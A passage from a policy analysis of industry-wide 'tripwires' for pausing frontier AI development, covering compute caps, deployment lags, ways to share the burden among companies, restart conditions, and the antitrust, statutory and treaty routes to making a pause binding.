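| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | Auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
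| Legal requirement | Auditor | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett think that the mutual auditor is close to the best balance between desirability and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require pauses. Under a contract, a developer could keep working and pay the penalty.

Because one failed model triggers the pause, the other companies have some idea of what to stop, although Alaga and Schuett don't specify how similar a model has to be to the failed one. The pause also has a natural end, since the failed model's developer knows what to fix.

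When a combined total, such as 43 incidents at five companies, crosses the threshold, no single model is responsible. The companies would therefore have to agree in advance which activities to stop, such as all training runs above a certain size. The investigation would have to cover all five companies and might find a different cause at each. No company could end the pause just by fixing its own model.

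### Rationing computing power

Several proposals from 2026 would limit a company's whole research effort, which avoids the question of which models are similar. Most are meant as standing rules, but they could also take effect after a crossing.

The bluntest option from the AI Futures Project is a full stop on capability work. Every frontier company would have to use all its computing power to run existing models for outside customers, so it could keep earning money but not train anything new. The group sees this as a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data and still find ways to run models more efficiently.

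A milder option sets minimum shares of computing power for two uses. For example, each company would use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. To stop companies from passing off capability work as safety research, the group would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that cheated would then pay for the research and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

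The AI Futures Project also wants the government to measure frontier capabilities and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. The group does not propose a fixed schedule for these adjustments, but adding one would create a collective tripwire with a graduated response. For example, the schedule could raise every company's minimum customer share from 50% to 70% if the industry's record capability level rose too fast.

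In November, two of its researchers proposed a simpler limit, a cap on the share of each company's computing power that goes to capability research (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and moves most of the difference to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

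Their cap depends on knowing what the chips are used for. Each company would log every job, classify it as capability work or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Research that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capability work. On the proposal's website, they suggest a report every two weeks and argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

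These proposals take computing power from capability research, but it could also come from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in a model where a regulator limits both the loss to customers and the delay to each new capability. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best tested rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

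These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and the model's limit on delays restricts how much a slowdown could achieve. They still support specifying how companies use the time and computing power that a pause frees. A response rule that only required them to stop training would leave most of that benefit unused.

### Limits on the models used for AI research

Another option from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit becomes stricter when progress speeds up. At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one, but at twice that speed it would be 21 points behind. The rule would therefore be a small burden if AI did not accelerate its own development. The public would also probably get each new model before its developer could use it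 for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement works in a similar way. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and that power could easily serve as a response rule. For example, the normal wait might be 60 days and rise to 180 after a crossing.

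Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

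Companies can begin delaying the use of new models within days of a crossing, because they only have to switch their research agents back to older models. This also suits cases where the newest agents caused the incidents. Enforcing the delay is harder, because auditors must be able to tell whether an agent is doing AI research. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could also run forbidden agents on computing power that nobody monitors. Limits on models therefore need nearly the same records as limits on computing power.

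Lifland and Dean's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates a compute cap as about equal to a deployment lag or slightly better. Its ideal policy combines the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag does more in the long run. After a crossing, a cap would also slow work that human researchers do without AI.

### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has tried two of these measures without an industry-wide trigger. It has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

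In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. The company moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

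In Lifland's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks matters much less than the 14-day wait. If other research continued, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of its effect. A rule that stopped only pretraining would let companies continue most of the work that makes models better.

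Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps because the steps help a company attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices influenced their choice, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice. A six-week delay is harder to get rivals to copy, because they gain six weeks by not delaying.

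### Anthropic's commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's scaling policy also describes three situations, dependent on its competitors, in which the company has promised to act. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
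| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

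These commitments leave out the case that most needs a collective rule. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals all have highly capable models. If all four rivals have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them. If one of the four has weak safeguards, the second commitment no longer applies, and the first doesn't either, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead. Anthropic is then no longer obliged to delay, even though the industry's total risk has gone up. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

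The commitments also bind only Anthropic, which judges for itself whether a situation they cover has arisen and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that this is a general weakness of promises that depend on rivals, because they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, and companies tend not to do that.

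Irving would instead have one company stop capability work first, on its own terms, and resume if the others do not follow. During the pause, the company would move staff to alignment and product work and watch how its rivals respond. It would lose time if they carried on.

Anthropic's commitments would become a collective tripwire only if every frontier developer adopted the same text and a certifier decided when it applied. The text would also have to cover the case the commitments omit, for example by requiring stronger safeguards from all five companies and penalizing the one that lacked them.

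### Sharing the burden between a leader and two followers

Even if every company accepts a duty to slow down, they can disagree about who should slow down most. Suppose three companies use a total of 100,000 chips for capability research. The leader, L, has 60,000, and its followers, F and G, have 30,000 and 10,000. After a crossing, they must together take 30,000 chips off this work. The table shows how many chips each company would still use for it under different rules.

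| Rule | L | F | G | L's share of the remaining chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Equal cuts of 10,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 71% |
| Proportional cuts of 30% | 42,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 | 60% |
| Progressive cuts | 35,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| By responsibility, if L's new model set the record that crossed the limit | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 43% |
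| By responsibility, if F caused 60% of the rise in incidents and L and G 20% each | 54,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 77% |

Equal cuts favour the leader and end G's research altogether. Proportional cuts leave the companies' relative positions unchanged. The progressive rule in the table exempts each company's first 10,000 chips, then cuts a quarter of the next 20,000 and two-thirds of the rest, so the followers gain relative to the leader. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes something similar, with a tax on research computing power that rises with the amount, a hard cap above it, and a separate cap on single training runs.

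Cuts assigned by responsibility can favour either the leader or the follower. When the indicator is the highest capability score, the leader usually moves it, so the follower could catch up without doing anything. When the indicator is the number of incidents, a careless follower can fall far behind.

Any rule that improves a company's position after a crossing gives it a reason to welcome one, or even to cause one. Alaga and Schuett warn that lagging companies might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and that leading companies might dishonestly trigger one to hold back rivals. Proportional cuts largely remove this incentive. However, F then loses 30% of its research chips whether it caused most of the incidents or none, so it has less reason to prevent them.

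A mixture would probably work best for incidents. If the companies cut 20,000 chips in proportion to their holdings and 10,000 by responsibility for the incidents, L would keep 46,000, F 18,000 and G 6,000. F would lose 40% of its research chips instead of 30%, which gives it a reason to be careful without doing it serious harm. The responsibility part should stay small because, like individual quotas, it adds to the incentive to hide incidents. For a capability score, the whole cut should be proportional. Otherwise the leader would lose extra chips for building a better model, even if its safeguards were the best.

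The AI Futures Project is right that a compute rule applies to all companies equally, but a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research can cut one company's research by a much larger proportion than another's. Suppose L has many customers and uses 30% of its computing power for capability research, while G has few customers and uses 80%. A 15% cap would cut the computing power L uses for this research by half and G's by 81%. G would also have to find customers for its spare chips or leave them idle.

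### When developers may resume

The simplest restart condition is that the indicator falls back below its limit, but this doesn't work for some indicators. The highest capability score does not fall during a pause, because the best model still exists, so the pause would never end. The speed of progress drops to zero as soon as companies stop releasing better models, so the pause would end almost immediately, before anything was fixed. An incident count may fall only because companies are running fewer agents. The certifier should also require evidence that the companies have dealt with what caused the crossing, and judge incident counts relative to the number of agents in use.

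Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming harder than the test that caused the pause. For example, a model that failed one set of tests might have to pass a more demanding and varied set. A pooled count could likewise have a lower limit for resuming than for stopping. If both limits were 40 and the quarterly totals were 41, 39, 42 and 38, the industry would stop, start, stop and start within a year. If companies could resume only at 30 or below, they would stay paused throughout.

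A lower limit for restarting also makes it less likely that companies resume because of one lucky month. In the earlier example, incidents normally average 10 a month and the alarm sounds at 18. Suppose the average has doubled to 20 and the companies have not yet fixed the cause. If they could resume after any month with fewer than 18 incidents, they would have a 30% chance of doing so each month. If they needed 12 or fewer, the chance would be only 4%. Once the average had returned to 10, they would have a 79% chance of meeting the stricter condition each month. Requiring two such months in a row would nearly rule out a mistaken restart, but a justified one would then take almost three months on average.

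Someone also has to confirm that the companies have met the condition. If each company decided for itself, those with few incidents would probably resume first, and the others would feel pressure to follow. The certifier is the obvious choice, but it could be as slow to lift a pause as to declare one.

Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring a long slump. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long stop low, because people won't forget such a useful technology. Both are discussing a general halt. A short limit on research, such as sixty days, with companies still serving customers, is much less likely to frighten investors away. Like WHO's emergency recommendations, the pause could lapse after that period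 unless the certifier renewed it, which would reassure investors further.

### Stored-up computing power and data

A pause can also lead to unusually fast progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines "overhang" as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if allowed to. Restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly and companies can largely catch up to where they would have been without it.

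The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If a company's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will have about 16% more after sixty days and 150% more after a year. Companies can also collect training data during the pause, and Alaga and Schuett note that researchers limited to small models could develop better methods and then apply them all at once to large ones. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and considers it a greater danger in long international agreements than in short national ones.

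Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and prefers an adjustable speed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate. Nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable, and a pause that ends too early may add no time to the critical period, or even shorten it.

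Companies could therefore restart in stages. If a crossing had cut capability research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15%, the cap could rise by ten percentage points a month, returning research to its earlier share in about five months. *We're not ready* describes a more cautious version, in which developers advance only as far as they can with negligible risk of catastrophe and then pause again. The AI Futures Project's compute proposal includes a rule that bars companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data. Companies could extend that rule to any training data they produced during the pause.

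Auditors cannot stop researchers from having ideas during a pause, so some catching up afterward is unavoidable. If the tripwire measures the speed of progress, a burst of new models after the restart could trigger it again. The companies should not exempt the months after a restart from the measurement, because a sudden jump in capability is dangerous whether or not a pause helped to cause it.

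## What could make the duty legally binding

If company E releases its model on the tenth day of a sixty-day pause, the consequences depend on the legal form of its duty to pause. Under a collective tripwire, that duty could come from a public pledge, a contract, a licence, a statute or a treaty.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Against whom | How a company could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody directly, though regulators can punish false claims about keeping it | Companies that say they follow it | Announce that it no longer follows it |
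| Contract | The other companies, through a court or arbitrator | Companies that signed | Give notice, or break it and pay damages |
| Licence condition | The agency that grants the licence | Companies that need the licence | Give up the licensed activity |
| Statute | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Every company the law covers | Leave the country's market, or get the law changed |
| Treaty | Other governments, for example through trade restrictions | Governments, which then have to bind their own companies | Persuade its government to withdraw |

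### The White House Accord

The most prominent pledge of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's official term for AI. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

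1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

All four layers operate inside a single company. The accord has no industry-wide indicator and no threshold, so nothing can trigger a shared duty. It also sets no penalty and no deadline, although *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

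The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and could use these meetings to choose an indicator. They also acknowledged that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

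The lack of a shared duty may explain why everyone could sign. Two weeks earlier, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

A pledge can have some indirect legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk a lawsuit. But it could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations argued that voluntary transparency would not be enough without binding federal standards, and that the government, rather than the companies, should set those standards.

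### Contracts and US antitrust law

If the companies signed a contract, A to D could sue E for releasing its model early. The main obstacle is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. But some are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output.

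*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | The companies have no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract with one another | High | They agree to limit what they develop and sell |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor | In between | The auditor is independent, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
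| A law requires the pause | None | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause work also make an illegal agreement easier to prove. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties would all be evidence for the plaintiffs.

The companies would reply that they acted for safety. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 from a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous designs. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that courts cannot exempt an industry on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

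AI companies might do better for two reasons. First, courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar or when an industry cannot function without some cooperation. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college sports because teams have to agree on the rules of the game, although the defendant, the national college sports association, still lost. Second, Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies, whereas the engineers' clients could choose to pay for a safer design.

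A pooled trigger would probably be harder to defend than coordinated pausing, which stops only work on models similar to one that failed a test. Under the shared limit of 40 incidents, company B would have to stop after only four of its own. A plaintiff could ask why the companies didn't choose a less restrictive rule that stopped only the worst performers. The companies would need evidence that the total itself was dangerous.

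Losing would be expensive, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose ten million customers pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that a two-month pause made the service 10% less valuable. The customers have lost $40 million, so the award is $120 million, and any one of the companies may have to pay all of it. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so if the pause were illegal, E could release its model and the others could not stop it.

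The companies could try to avoid the courts by each depositing money with a third party. E would then forfeit its deposit if it broke the pause. But the deposits would be further evidence of an agreement.

### Pooling the risk data

Exchanging figures is legally safer than agreeing to stop. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that most safety collaboration, including sharing incident reports, is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The legal risk comes from sharing commercially sensitive details, such as planned prices and release dates, which rivals could use to coordinate. Incident counts contain little such information. Test scores for an unreleased model are more sensitive because they show rivals how strong a competitor's next product will be.

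A neutral data collector reduces the risk by receiving each company's figures and publishing only the total. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidelines for surveys of prices and wages in health care, which lawyers also used in other industries. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if it met these conditions:

- A third party ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five organisations contributed to each published figure.
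- None of them accounted for more than 25% of the figure.

The five developers in the opening example would fail this test because Company C's 12 incidents are 28% of the total of 43, and Company E's 11 are nearly 26%. Using data that old would also slow the tripwire. However, the guidelines did not make other exchanges illegal, and incident counts are less sensitive than prices.

A neutral collector gives no protection if the underlying agreement is illegal, as the fines on AC-Treuhand for its work with cartels show. The companies should therefore keep the data exchange legally separate from any agreement to pause, so that the exchange could survive if a court struck down that agreement.

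In 2015, Congress exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Felstead supports a draft law from the Law Reform Institute that would extend this exemption to information about risks from frontier models.

Another existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason, and companies that register a project can limit damages to actual losses. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. A sixty-day pause with a published trigger could fit that description.

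### The subscribers' lawsuit and the requests for a waiver

In June, Felstead warned that the prospect of lawsuits could deter companies from cooperating. The first lawsuit came on 18 September 2026, before any joint pause, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

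The companies have two good defences. Plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, and the short public endorsements of September contained no terms to keep. US law also lets competitors jointly ask the government for legislation, even if it would reduce competition, and much of what the leaders said called for government action. A win on these grounds would give little indication of how a court would treat a contract with a threshold and penalties.

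Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A Justice Department promise not to sue would be of limited use, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like these subscribers. The president's approval would not be enough either. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about and approved it. The regular meetings under the White House Accord are therefore not automatically protected from antitrust suits.

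The Defense Production Act could provide a real antitrust waiver. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that help national defence, and the companies can then cite that approval to defend themselves in antitrust cases. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But the law exists mainly to secure supplies, so a court might not accept it as a basis for slowing production.

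Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the business group's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators withdrew their main general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject.

Simply restoring the old guidelines would not help much. They presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had at most 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. A pause meant to cover every frontier developer would fail both tests.

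The experts' preference makes sense for exchanging data, where companies may be more afraid than they need to be. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific plan. For the pause itself, guidance leaves too much risk, because private plaintiffs can still sue. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove that risk.

### EU competition law

The European Union's rules are similar but set out more clearly when an agreement is exempt. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and mentions limits on "technical development" by name. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. But an agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it.

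In 1999, the European Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers jointly stop producing their least efficient models. It counted both lower pollution and savings for buyers as benefits. AI companies could argue that a pause has comparable benefits for the public. But the discontinued machines all wasted energy, while a collective tripwire would also hold back AI models that had caused no harm. A temporary stop to all new frontier models might also count as eliminating competition. As in the US, companies do not break competition law by doing what another law forces them to do.

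### The federal bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | What the government could block | Limit on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Models that it has not approved | No |
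| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft published on 2 December | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Yes |

Under all three proposals, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced models, and states could keep stronger laws. They differ in whether the government could respond to conditions across the whole industry.

**FRONTIER Act.** Reps. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original bill on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, as the risk that one developer's model contributes to a single very harmful incident.

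The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how the Commerce Secretary could stop such a model. After a preliminary assessment, the Secretary could suspend its development or use for 45 days. A longer order, of up to 90 days, would require a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and each renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 60 days could bring a fine of $600 million, far more than California or New York can impose for a missing incident report.

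These orders could not easily enforce a collective tripwire. Even if the industry reported 43 incidents, the Secretary would have to show that B's own model was dangerous, and four minor incidents would hardly be enough evidence. The bill would give a new Under Secretary for AI Security the incident reports of every frontier developer. That official could calculate the industry's total but could not order anyone to stop because of it. The government could not use another law instead, because the emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

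These details come from the July version. Hashim and colleagues describe Trahan's revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the original, it would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

A separate bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This would make a pause easier to carry out, but the grounds for an order would again be dangerous systems rather than an industry total.

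The MONITOR Act, a bill from Schiff, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. Each approval concerns one model, but a licensing system could be a good basis for a collective tripwire. The law would only have to add that the regulator approves no new models for sixty days after a threshold is crossed. E would then break the law if it released its model on the tenth day.

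There is a precedent in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear regulator issued no new operating licences for almost a year. However, a law that required licences for releasing AI models but did not cover research would leave a company free to keep improving its models internally.

The draft **SAFE AI Act** comes closest to a collective tripwire. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Beyer and Jacobs, and a Republican, Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs, which could include computing power.

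Whether that power covers a collective tripwire depends on how CAISI uses it. If each company specifies a limit for its own models, CAISI would be enforcing a set of single-company tripwires. It could instead create a collective tripwire by applying one formula to every company. For example, it could cut every company's computing power for capability research by 30% whenever the industry's record score rose by more than 28 points in a year.

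The quoted words don't require such a formula or clearly rule it out, and that ambiguity would invite a legal challenge. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The sponsors could avoid much of this risk by stating in the bill that CAISI may base its limits on industry-wide data.

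OpenAI has supported part of what such a limit would need. According to ABC News, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called in September for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a bill with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027. At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, the record score would rise by 21 points in those 18 months, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

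### Treaties

A national law cannot stop developers abroad who don't sell in that country, so a worldwide tripwire would need a treaty. Treaties bind governments, so each government would still have to pass a law binding its own companies. Other governments could respond to a violation with trade restrictions, but no world court could force a major power to halt an AI project.

Governments can also leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty could delay any withdrawal announced during a pause until the pause ends, which would at least stop a government from legally escaping a duty that had already begun.

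### Companies that did nothing wrong

In the opening example, company B could object that it has to stop because the other four companies had 39 incidents between them. A US court heard a similar complaint in 2010. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months, halting work on 33 wells. Less than four weeks later, a federal judge blocked the order because the government had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous. The government issued a new order in July and lifted it in October. A similar ruling, made just as quickly, would end a sixty-day AI pause before it was half over.

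Congress could reduce this risk by writing the pooled threshold into the law. The certifier would have to show only that the total had passed the threshold, not that B was dangerous. The US Constitution generally gives people a right to a hearing when the government singles them out, but not when a general rule affects them. In 1915, the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. It reasoned that not everyone can have a direct say in a rule that affects more than a few people. A court might still require hearings for a rule that covers only five developers.

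B should at least be able to challenge the count. If it could show that three of the 43 incidents were duplicates, the total would fall to 40 and the industry would not have crossed the threshold. To show that, B would need to see its rivals' confidential reports. Courts often solve this problem by showing such evidence only to lawyers and experts who have promised to keep it secret. The law could also set a short deadline for the ruling, such as ten days, and keep the pause in force until then.

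The government would probably not have to compensate B. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a total of 32 months of bans on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

A legal rule can still be unfair. The halt in nuclear licensing also affected companies that had done nothing wrong, but the accident had exposed weaknesses in training and emergency planning across the industry. A collective pause is easiest to justify when developers share the problem in this way. If C alone caused most of the incidents, putting most of the burden on C would be fairer.

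### Protection for the leading companies

A law could also protect the leading companies from competition. Audits and licences cost a small developer more relative to its revenue, and a pause may stop other companies from catching up, depending on how companies share the burden. The leading companies also have the most influence over the rules.

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill puts the company's business interests first and is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also worries that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. The whaling limits show that this danger is serious, since members who benefit from a loose limit tend to defend it.

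The usual reply is to exempt small developers, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act does in stages. A developer has no duties until it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the heavier duties start when it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. The requirement for ongoing independent assessments starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

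But officials could raise these thresholds, not lower them. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, as in Anthropic's earlier example, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations using fewer than 10²⁶ a year later, and would then be exempt. A tripwire law should therefore also cover any developer whose models score above a set level.

### Abuse by governments

Officials could misuse the power to stop a whole industry. They might exaggerate the danger to gain control over AI companies, or keep renewing a pause after the danger had passed. They might also exempt the government. The July version of the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a tripwire law had a similar exclusion, a government could continue its own AI projects while every company had to stop.

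However, governments can already restrict AI companies, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability whose seriousness is disputed. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, objects that the department used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. It argues that Congress should fix this with legislation, whether or not the decision was right.

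The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have stricter limits. They would expire, and the company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. A collective tripwire could have the same limits, and a published numerical threshold would leave officials less discretion than a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk".

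Officials could still influence a close count by choosing which incidents to include, either to start a pause or to avoid one. Companies would have no reason to object if officials avoided a pause, so the law would have to let people outside the industry challenge a refusal to declare that the threshold has been crossed.
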